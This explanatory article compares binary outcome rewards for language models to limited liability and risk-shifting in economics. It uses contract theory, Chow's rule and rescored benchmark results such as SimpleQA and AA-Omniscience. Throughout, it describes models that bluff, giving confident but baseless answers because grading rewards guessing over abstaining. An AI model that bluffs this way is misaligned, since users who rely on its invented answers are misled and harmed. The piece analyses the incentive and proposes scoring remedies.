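# Limited liability for language models: why outcome rewards encourage confident guessing

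## How models are graded, and what economists mean by limited liability

Developers improve large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by scoring their answers. The most common scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Economists have long studied a similar arrangement, called limited liability, in which people share in the gains from a decision but escape the losses. The comparison helps explain why language models so often give confident answers with little basis, and it suggests some remedies.

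### Questions, answers and scores

A model can respond to a question by answering or by abstaining, for example by writing "I don't know". A grader then gives the response a numerical score. The grader is often a short program that compares the response with a reference answer. When a correct answer can take several forms, such as 1.5 or 3/2, developers tend to use a second language model instead.

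SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, is a typical case. Its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. But the headline figure is usually accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which treats abstentions the same as errors.

Developers first use scores like these as rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers practice questions. The training procedure adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Later, developers compare such scores on benchmarks when they choose between models.

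The dominant form of this training, according to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on answers that a program can check. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the boxed answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the grader accepts the final answer. It is also a binary reward, so giving no answer earns the same 0 as giving a wrong one.

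The lower value need not be 0. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a common training algorithm, gives 0 and −1 as the typical choices. Under a binary rule, a model that writes "I don't know" gets the same −1 as a model that answers wrongly, because neither has produced a correct answer. Whenever an error and an abstention earn the same reward, guessing can't score worse than abstaining, whether that reward is 0 or −1.

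Benchmarks affect models less directly, through the developers who read them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, because they consult the scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. The group, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examined ten influential benchmarks from leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, sets real programming problems, and a model that submits a broken patch scores the same as one that says it can't solve the problem. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that might give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 it might give a fair answer with some factual errors.

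It is harder to establish how much these ten benchmarks influence developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI published results on many of them. This shows that the companies pay attention to the benchmarks, but not that anyone dropped a more honest model because it scored lower.

Choosing a model by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern with slightly different figures, with 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini, against 22% and 26% for the newer model.

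The original gap in accuracy mostly reflected the models' willingness to guess rather than what they knew. When the researchers stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy reflects only part of this ranking, because it gives a wrong answer and no answer the same score.

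### Hallucinations and bluffs

OpenAI uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement from a language model. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Some hallucinations are bluffs, meaning confident answers with little basis. The preprint that preceded the benchmark study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), takes the word from written exams, where students who do not know an answer may write a plausible one anyway. Bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date.

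Other hallucinations come from errors in the training text. If that text repeats a popular myth often enough, the model may repeat the myth as if it had good grounds for it. The model is not really bluffing, and a new scoring rule will help much less, because it can only discourage answers when the model has some sign that it is unsure.

One rough way to tell the difference is to ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. Its first answer could be read as 3 July or 7 March, although the prompt asked for the day first. It then gave 15 June and 1 January.

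The true date is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes scattered answers like these as confabulation, in which the model answers without enough knowledge and its answers contradict one another from one sample to the next. The test is imperfect because a model can also repeat the same bad guess.

The gaps in a model's knowledge come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, rather than from scoring. Some facts appear in that text only once, or never. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The incentive account tries to explain why later training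 leaves so many of these wrong guesses in place.

It also assumes that a model has some usable signal of how likely its answers are to be correct. The standard for such a signal is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

### Limited liability in law and in economics

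Limited liability began as a rule of company law. A shareholder can lose the money invested in a company and, with rare exceptions, nothing more. If someone puts £1,000 into a company that collapses owing £1 million, the creditors can take what the company owns but not the shareholder's house. New York passed the first modern law of this kind in 1811, and England followed in 1855. Edward William Cox, an English critic, complained that year that the rule let people speculate for profit without answering for their losses. Its defenders reasonably replied that few people would put savings into a large enterprise if its failure could ruin them.

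Economists borrowed the idea of limited liability from company law and applied it to anyone who acts for someone else. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. A principal wants something done, and an agent does it. The agent chooses between actions that take different amounts of effort and make good outcomes more or less likely. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so the payments she promises can depend only on the outcome. Because she gets the results while he puts in the effort, he may do less than she would like. Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where companies worried that customers with fire cover would take less care to prevent fires.

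In this model, limited liability means that no payment may be negative. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits Sappington (1983) with the version in which the principal may not charge the agent. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) applies the same condition to an agent who can privately gather information before acting, which is a little closer to the position of a language model answering a question. The minimum payment need not be zero, however, because liability is limited as long as the agent's loss is capped, however bad the outcome.

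A numerical example from Dütting and colleagues gives a sense of what a principal can do without going below the floor. A project can turn out to be worth 0, 1 or 7 to her. The agent has these options:

- Doing nothing costs him nothing and yields 0.
- Moderate effort costs him 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability.
- High effort costs him 2 and yields 7 five times out of six, and otherwise 1.

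Suppose she pays him 0, 1 and 3 for the respective outcomes. Moderate effort then leaves him 2 − 1 = 1 on average and high effort only 8/3 − 2 = 2/3, so he chooses moderate effort. If she stops paying for the middle outcome, and so offers 0, 0 and 3, both levels of effort leave him 1/2 on average. By the usual convention he breaks the tie in her favour and chooses high effort, which raises her average return from 2 to 3.5. She does this without fining him, by changing only how the pay for one outcome compares with the pay for another.

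Without the floor she could do slightly better. High effort produces 6 on average at a cost of 2, so she could sell him the whole project in advance for up to 4. He would then bear every gain and loss from his choices and have no reason to slack. Economists treat the floor as a real constraint because an agent without money cannot pay that price.

### The fund manager and the model

A familiar example is the manager of a hedge fund (a private investment pool), who often takes 20% of the gains and repays none of the losses. The manager would collect $2 million of a $10 million gain, while the investors would bear all of a $10 million loss. A manager who sees no good trade and leaves the money in cash earns nothing from this fee (ignoring interest), which is the same as the manager would earn from it after a bad bet.

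Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The funds' contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0% of profits, but investors paid 49.6% of their combined gross profits in these fees, because the winning funds collected and the losing funds refunded nothing. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. Most contracts require a fund to make up earlier losses before charging again, but that protection often lapses because managers tend to close funds after large losses and investors tend to leave. By the study's estimate, investors paid $69.8 billion more than they would have under a symmetrical fee. These figures measure the asymmetry's cost to investors and do not by themselves show that it led managers to take bigger risks.

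The asymmetry also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that unskilled managers can game any fee structure that doesn't penalize underperformance, and earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers. A grader who rewards only correct answers has a similar problem telling lucky guesses from knowledge.

| | Hedge fund | Language model with a binary reward |
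|---|---|---|
| Principal | The investors | The developer, and behind the developer the users |
| Agent | The manager | The model |
| Pay | A share of the gains, often 20% | 1 for a correct answer |
| Floor | No performance fee, and no refund of losses | 0 or −1, for errors and abstentions alike |
| Hidden information | Whether gains came from skill or luck | How likely the answer was to be correct |
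| Who bears the loss | The investors | Whoever relies on the wrong answer |

The comparison is weakest in the first row. In the textbook model, the principal sets the pay and suffers the bad outcomes. With a language model, the developer sets the reward, but much of the harm falls on users, such as someone who relies on a lift capacity limit that the model invented. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats the organisation that adopts a model as the principal, and stresses that this organisation can neither know the model's characteristics beforehand nor verify all its actions later. The developer has more access, but a grader that checks only the final answer still cannot distinguish knowledge from a good guess.

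Dütting and colleagues imagine a brand that pays real money for an AI marketing agent, with the amount depending on profit or audience engagement. A training reward, by contrast, is only a number, and a language model owns no wealth, so a negative reward takes nothing away from it. The analogy between pay and reward concerns how the number for an error compares with the numbers for a correct answer and for not answering.

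A developer can change the reward so that a wrong answer earns less reward than an abstention. An investor has less freedom, because nobody can collect from a manager who has no money.

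## The confidence at which guessing pays

How much less a wrong answer should earn than an abstention depends on how sure the developer wants the model to be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer scores c points, an abstention a points and a wrong answer w points, where c is higher than w. An answer with probability p of being correct earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining earns a for certain. Answering therefore earns more when

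p > (a − w) / (c − w).

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence, t. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, then t is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or one half. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is better than abstaining, while one with a 40% chance loses 0.2 points. Under the usual rule, an abstention and an error both score 0, so t is zero and a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining.

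Some exams for people also penalise errors or reward blanks. Kalai and colleagues list several, including the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. These give 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for an error, so the confidence threshold for guessing is 25%. Each question has five options, so a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, less than a blank earns. A student who can rule out one option breaks even by guessing, and one who can rule out two should guess.

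### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues prove a general form of the zero-threshold case in their Observation 1. A question has a finite number of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader marks each response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker knows these rules but not which responses earn a 1, and may hold any beliefs about which ones do. Abstaining is then never optimal.

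The proof starts with the probability the test-taker assigns to the grader marking each response 1. At least one response is certain to earn a 1, so these probabilities add up to at least 1. A finite list of zeros can't add up to 1, so at least one response has a positive probability of earning the point. That response isn't an abstention, because abstentions always score 0. Its expected score is therefore higher than the expected score of abstaining, which is zero.

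The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model without any information about someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. If it guessed 10,000 such birthdays, it would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it would still have higher accuracy than a model that said "I don't know" every time.

The size of the advantage depends on the format of the test, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows with four older benchmarks. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) require the model to write its own answer. Random text is almost never correct on these tests, so a guess helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

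Observation 1 also applies to models that can search the web, since a search sometimes finds nothing useful and guessing still scores better on average than abstaining. It doesn't cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. The Bias Benchmark for QA has many such questions. One describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The result also assumes that answering carries no penalty of its own. Even a small penalty for response length could make a 1-in-365 guess score worse on average than abstaining.

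### Penalties and credits

The threshold depends only on the gaps between the three payoffs, so adding the same number to all three doesn't change it. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because that number cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

A penalty for errors is interchangeable with a credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, adding L to each score gives 1 + L, L and 0. Dividing by 1 + L then gives 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so a penalty of 3 points creates the same incentives as a credit of 0.75 points. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the credit because it equals the threshold. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

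| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstaining, it should guess even when it is unlikely to be correct. With a 5% chance of being correct, guessing gives an average reward of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, while abstaining gives −1. A rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has no negative rewards, yet it discourages guessing when the chance of being correct is below 50%. A lower limit on the reward therefore does no harm by itself, as long as the developer rewards "I don't know" more than a wrong answer.

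In an ordinary contract, adding a constant to every payment matters a good deal because the principal has to fund the payments and the agent can turn down a contract that pays too little. Neither reason applies to training a language model, since points cost the developer no money and the model can't refuse to be trained.

### Chow's rule

Engineers worked out this threshold long before language models existed. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an analysis of pattern-recognition systems that could either classify an input or reject it, for instance so that a person could look at it. Under what is now called Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates that threshold to the extra penalty for rejecting an input rather than classifying it correctly,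 divided by the extra penalty for misclassifying it. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the break-even confidence.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer. The system should then answer only when its confidence is above 80%. It doesn't need a precise probability, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same 80% threshold to products that look up documents before they answer, by deducting 4 points for each error. With no deduction, the score is ordinary accuracy.

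A penalty for errors may change nothing if it is too small. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that with two classes and a penalty of 1 for an error, the penalty for rejecting should be less than 0.5, the average penalty for a random guess. Otherwise the system does better by always classifying. Similarly, on a multiple-choice test with four options, even blind guessing raises the expected score if a wrong answer loses less than a third of a point.

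Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice according to *Abstaining Classification*. Errors in confidence can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model is 80% sure of answers that are correct 60% of the time. Answering seems to be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points per question, but it is actually worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Under a binary rule, the same overconfidence doesn't lower the score, because the model should answer anyway. A developer who looks only at accuracy therefore has little reason to improve a model's calibration.

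### Rescoring two models on SimpleQA

In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published on OpenAI's website, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting one point for each error reverses the ranking, with GPT-5-mini scoring 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 and o4-mini scoring 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51.

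A far smaller penalty would still put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. Their scores are equal when 0.22 − 0.26L = 0.24 − 0.75L, so any penalty L above about 0.041 is enough. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than GPT-5-mini but got only 2 more right. In the separate run in *Nature*, the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.08, which is still very small.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) rescored four sets of published results in this way and found eight pairs of models whose ranking reverses at a penalty below 2.3. One pair reverses at 0.041, the same penalty as for the two models above. Another reverses at 0.834, beyond which a model with 16% accuracy scores higher than one with 39%.

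*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this second pair. The benchmark had 6,000 difficult factual questions, and models were told that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, still got about 49% wrong and 39% right. Claude 4.5 Haiku got about 22% wrong and 16% right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Haiku scores higher, averaging about −0.06 per question compared with −0.10 for GPT-5.

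Under such scoring, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both SimpleQA models, which fall below zero at a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues, who use the same penalty, acknowledge that this program would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would indeed have been better off without most of these models on questions this hard.

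Rescoring also can't show how a model would behave if its developer trained it under the new rule. Predicting that would require knowing how many of the skipped questions the model could have answered correctly. If GPT-5-mini had answered every question in the *Nature* run, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 16.0%, if every extra guess was wrong, to 79.2%, if every one was right.

The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. When Kalai and colleagues told the model that abstaining would earn nothing, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were correct, so abstaining had been the better choice under any penalty for wrong answers above roughly a tenth of a point.

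### The same payoffs for developers

A developer who picks models by accuracy rewards guessing in the same way, even if training never used a binary reward. Suppose two versions of a model have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure. That version loses a point whenever it withholds a guess that would have been right, and gains nothing by withholding a wrong one. The version that always guesses will therefore have the higher accuracy, and the developer will release it.

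Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tested. Grok 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 36%, but its score under a rule that deducts one point per error rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, likewise argues that grading without a penalty encourages models and the labs that train them to attempt every question.

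The ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed came from four leaderboards. Five were from HELM Capabilities and six from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with three appearing on both. The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of fields.

| Benchmark | How a response earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
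| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Correct choice from a list | None |
| BBH | Correct choice or exact match | None |
| IFEval | Follows checkable instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Correct choice or equivalent answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Software patch passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

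WildBench shows that partial credit for abstaining isn't enough to discourage guessing. If graders follow its rubric and rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors, the score for abstaining (a) is lower than the score for a wrong answer (w), and the confidence threshold for guessing drops below zero. A model would then score higher by giving an answer it knew was flawed than by abstaining. This is a worse incentive than in the other nine benchmarks, where abstaining and answering wrongly score the same.

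Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and reports their calibration separately. This is useful, but it doesn't discourage wrong answers. A model that got everything wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Using language models as graders can strengthen the incentive to guess, because they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. The break-even rule depends on the probability that the grader accepts the answer, so a lenient grader raises the expected reward for bluffing.

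The survey covers only the most visible tests. HELM includes hundreds of others, a fraction of which accept "I don't know". But developers and customers mostly see the short leaderboards, so those scores are most likely to influence which models get released.

### What changed in 2026

Developers and testers began to give errors more attention during 2026, although most headline scores still don't distinguish errors from abstentions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. OpenAI's September launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later changed the number.

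Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the current version of AA-Omniscience. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% on the 2025 version, but the questions have changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A low rate alone is easy to achieve, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

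The clearest change is in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. In November 2025, none of its ten components penalised wrong answers more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience in version 4.0. According to Artificial Analysis, the benchmark makes up 15% of the index in version 5.0.1, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate.

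These weights imply a break-even confidence that depends on the model's current results. Suppose a model gets 1,200 of the 3,000 questions right and 540 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Replacing one abstention with a correct answer adds about 0.0025 points to its index score, while replacing one with a wrong answer subtracts about 0.0028. Answering therefore raises the expected score when the model is more than about 53% sure, which is close to the threshold that a penalty of 1 would set.

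Most of the remaining 85% still gives no reward for admitting ignorance. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts only correct answers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades command-line tasks as pass or fail. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, is stricter. It gives zero to a model that breaks something it should have left alone, however much of the task it completed, but a model that does nothing scores no better.

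Artificial Analysis defends the lack of a penalty for programming by arguing that attempts that might not work can still be useful. This is reasonable when tests catch a faulty patch immediately, because the user is then about as well off as with no patch. It is much less reasonable when the patch passes the tests and the fault is discovered only after people have started to rely on it.

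## Convex payoffs and taking risks at others' expense

Economists call it risk-shifting when someone chooses a riskier action because other people will bear the losses. In the classic account from company finance, *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) tried to explain why the owners of large companies don't put in a little of their own money and borrow the rest. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would then favour projects with enormous payoffs and very little chance of success. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own losses can't exceed a small stake.

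### A firm that owes 100

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100 and can choose one of two projects. The safe project returns 110. The risky one returns either 160 or 20, with equal probability. The creditors are paid first, up to 100, and the owners keep whatever is left. Because of limited liability, the owners don't have to make up a shortfall.

| | Safe project | Risky project, good result | Risky project, bad result | Risky project, average |
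|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Creditors | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 160 | 20 | 90 |

The risky project is worth 20 less on average, but it triples the owners' expected payoff. The creditors lose 40, of which 20 goes to the owners and 20 is lost to everyone. In Jensen and Meckling's general form, the owners' gain equals the creditors' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value. The owners will therefore choose a worse project whenever the creditors' loss is larger than that fall.

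Taking more risk can shift money from the creditors to the owners even when it doesn't lower the average return. If the risky project returned 200 or 20, its average would be 110, the same as the safe project's. The owners would then expect 50 and the creditors 60, so 40 would pass from the creditors to the owners.

Creditors who expect the owners to choose the original risky project will pay only 60 for the firm's promise to repay 100. The owners then have 60 from the loan and an expected 30 from the project, or 90 in all. If they could convince the creditors that they would choose the safe project, they would have 100 from the loan and 10 from the project, or 110 in all. The owners therefore bear the loss of 20 themselves, and it would be worth spending up to 20 on a convincing guarantee.

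Creditors can also write restrictions into the loan, for instance on dividends or further borrowing. But Jensen and Meckling doubted that restrictions could fully protect creditors. Full protection would require restrictions on most of what the firm does, and the creditors would practically have to manage it themselves.

Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a similar numerical example in 1972, but they thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, because a good investment usually raises the value of the shares and makes the firm better able to repay its debts. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, and that owners could sometimes gain from projects that reduced the firm's total value.

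### The floor as an option

The owners in effect hold a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. They can buy the firm back from its creditors for 100, and they will do so if it turns out to be worth 160 but not if it turns out to be worth 20. Jensen and Meckling used Robert Merton's result that a call option gains value when the value of the underlying asset becomes more variable. Two projects with the same average return can therefore be worth different amounts to the owners.

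If V is the firm's final value, the owners receive the larger of V − 100 and zero. The graph of this payoff is flat up to V = 100 and then rises one for one. This shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it. If the firm is certain to be worth 90, the owners get nothing. A gamble with equal chances of 20 and 160 also averages 90, but it gives the owners 30 on average, because they receive 60 if it succeeds and still lose nothing if it fails.

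The creditors' payoff has the opposite, concave shape. They receive V or 100, whichever is smaller, so their payoff rises with V up to 100 and then stays flat. Added risk can therefore only reduce their average payoff. If V is certain to be 90, they receive 90, while the gamble gives them 60 on average.

The floor affects the owners' choice only if they might reach it. If every available project always returned at least 100, the owners would bear all the gains and losses of their choice, so they would pick the project with the higher average return.

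### The same shape in a training reward

When errors do harm, a binary reward is a convex function of the answer's value to the user. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −3 because the user acts on it. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which equals the user's value with negative values replaced by zero. This is the payoff of a call option on the user's value with a strike price of zero.

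If a model is 40% sure of an answer, giving it has an expected value of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 for the user and an expected reward of 0.4 for the model. Silence is worth 0 to both, so guessing raises the model's expected reward even though the user would be better off with silence. The user benefits on average only from answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. A model that maximises its reward will also answer below that level, where the user should expect a loss.

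Cutting the value off at zero also removes the difference between small and large errors. If a wrong answer had a value of −30 to the user instead of −3, the user would want an answer only at about 97% confidence or more, but the binary reward would be the same.

As with the break-even confidence, the level of the floor doesn't matter. The option exists because the graph is flat between the user's worst outcome and silence, which earn the same reward.

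Users who know that the model bluffs can respond as the creditors do. Suppose a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 40% sure of the other half, and states all of them with the same confidence. Relying on a 95% answer is worth 0.8 to the user and relying on a 40% answer is worth −1.4, so relying on all of them is worth −0.3 on average. A sensible user who can't tell them apart will ignore the model. If the model kept silent when it was only 40% sure, the same user would gain an average of 0.4 per question. Bluffing therefore also hurts the developer, because careful people won't use its product. Less careful users will rely on the answers anyway and bear the loss themselves.

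### Agents who can gamble at will

Jensen and Meckling's owners have two projects to choose from. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, studied a much freer agent and asked what pay the principal should offer him. Their model runs as follows:

1. The principal offers a contract that sets the agent's pay for each possible output.
2. The agent chooses how much effort to make, and sees privately what it has produced.
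3. He may swap this result for any fair gamble, meaning one with the same average, at no cost.
4. The principal sees the final output and pays him accordingly.

Chief executives can be in this position when they learn early that a quarter's earnings will miss the target. They can cut maintenance, which improves reported earnings but adds a small risk of a serious breakdown.

An agent who cares only about his average pay gains from a gamble if it pays more on average than the guaranteed result he gives up. Suppose he can trade a guaranteed result x for a gamble that gives a better result z with probability p and a worse result w otherwise, where (1 − p)w + pz = x. If s is the pay schedule, his average pay from the gamble is (1 − p)s(w) + ps(z). The highest average pay he can get this way, for each x, is called the concave closure of the schedule. On a graph, it looks like a string pulled tight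 over the top of the pay curve.

The paper's first theorem follows directly from this. An agent who can gamble will earn the concave closure of any contract the principal offers, so she may as well offer him that closure as the contract. He then has no reason to gamble, and she does at least as well as before. If either of them dislikes risk, she does strictly better. The agent's utility must therefore be concave in output, a condition Barron and colleagues call the no-gaming constraint.

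Their second theorem shows that if the agent has limited liability and is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about average pay, the best contract for the principal is linear, with pay rising by the same amount for each extra unit of output. A convex contract would induce gambling. A contract that flattens out towards the top avoids this but gives the agent too little reason to work. The principal can get more effort by replacing it with a linear contract that leaves the agent equally well off but moves pay from poor results to good ones.

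The risk-neutral case is the relevant one for language models because reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize average reward. The assumption that gambling costs the agent nothing also fits quite well, since writing an invented date takes a model hardly more computation than writing "I don't know". When gambling does cost the agent something, Barron and colleagues find that the best contract is somewhat convex and approaches a straight line as the cost falls to zero.

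*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives another argument for linear pay. The principal doesn't know the full range of results that each action might produce, and she wants the contract with the best guaranteed payoff under limited liability. A linear contract is best because its average cost depends only on the average result, so she doesn't need to know the spread. Developers similarly can't predict how a model's confidence will vary over millions of questions.

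### A straight line through three outcomes

Barron and colleagues don't discuss test scores, and what follows is an extension of their theorem that they didn't make themselves. There are three outcomes, worth −3, 0 and 1 to the user. Keep the binary reward of 0 for an error and 1 for a correct answer, and draw a straight line between those two points. The line rises by 1 while the user's value rises by 4, so

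reward = (user's value + 3) / 4.

The linear contract then gives 0 points for an error, 1 for a correct answer, and 0.75 for abstaining. This abstention credit creates the same incentives as a 3-point penalty for errors. One of the training runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a penalty with the same break-even confidence of 75%.

The concave closure also gives 0.75. An agent who could replace silence with any fair gamble would choose a 75% chance of a correct answer and a 25% chance of an error, which is fair because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Under the binary reward, this gamble scores 0.75 on average, which is the credit the model receives for staying silent.

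| Confidence | User's expected gain from an answer | Reward for answering, minus reward for silence: binary | The same, with a credit of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| 40% | −1.4 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

With the credit, the model's gain from answering is always a quarter of the user's gain, so a model that maximises its reward answers exactly when the user would want it to.

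The case for the credit is stronger for a language model than for the agent in the theorem, because a guess at less than 75% confidence is worse than a fair gamble. Barron and colleagues allow only fair gambles, which don't in themselves hurt a risk-neutral principal. If the agent is risk-neutral too, the principal does equally well with any contract that has the same concave closure, including one that makes the agent gamble. But a guess at 40% confidence leaves even a risk-neutral user 1.4 worse off on average. The model also can't choose its odds as the agent can, because the question determines its chance of success.

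A developer can also set the credit for abstaining too high. With a credit of 0.9, the model abstains at 85% confidence, although an answer would be worth 0.4 to the user on average. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for an admission of uncertainty and 0 for an error. This payoff is concave but flat at the top, so by reward alone the model should never answer unless it is certain.

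The trained model still answered many questions. It abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It would otherwise have got most of the questions it skipped wrong. The training also included a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, and according to the paper, this preserved the correct answers. So a reward that doesn't favour correct answers over silence can work reasonably well if another part of the training favours them.

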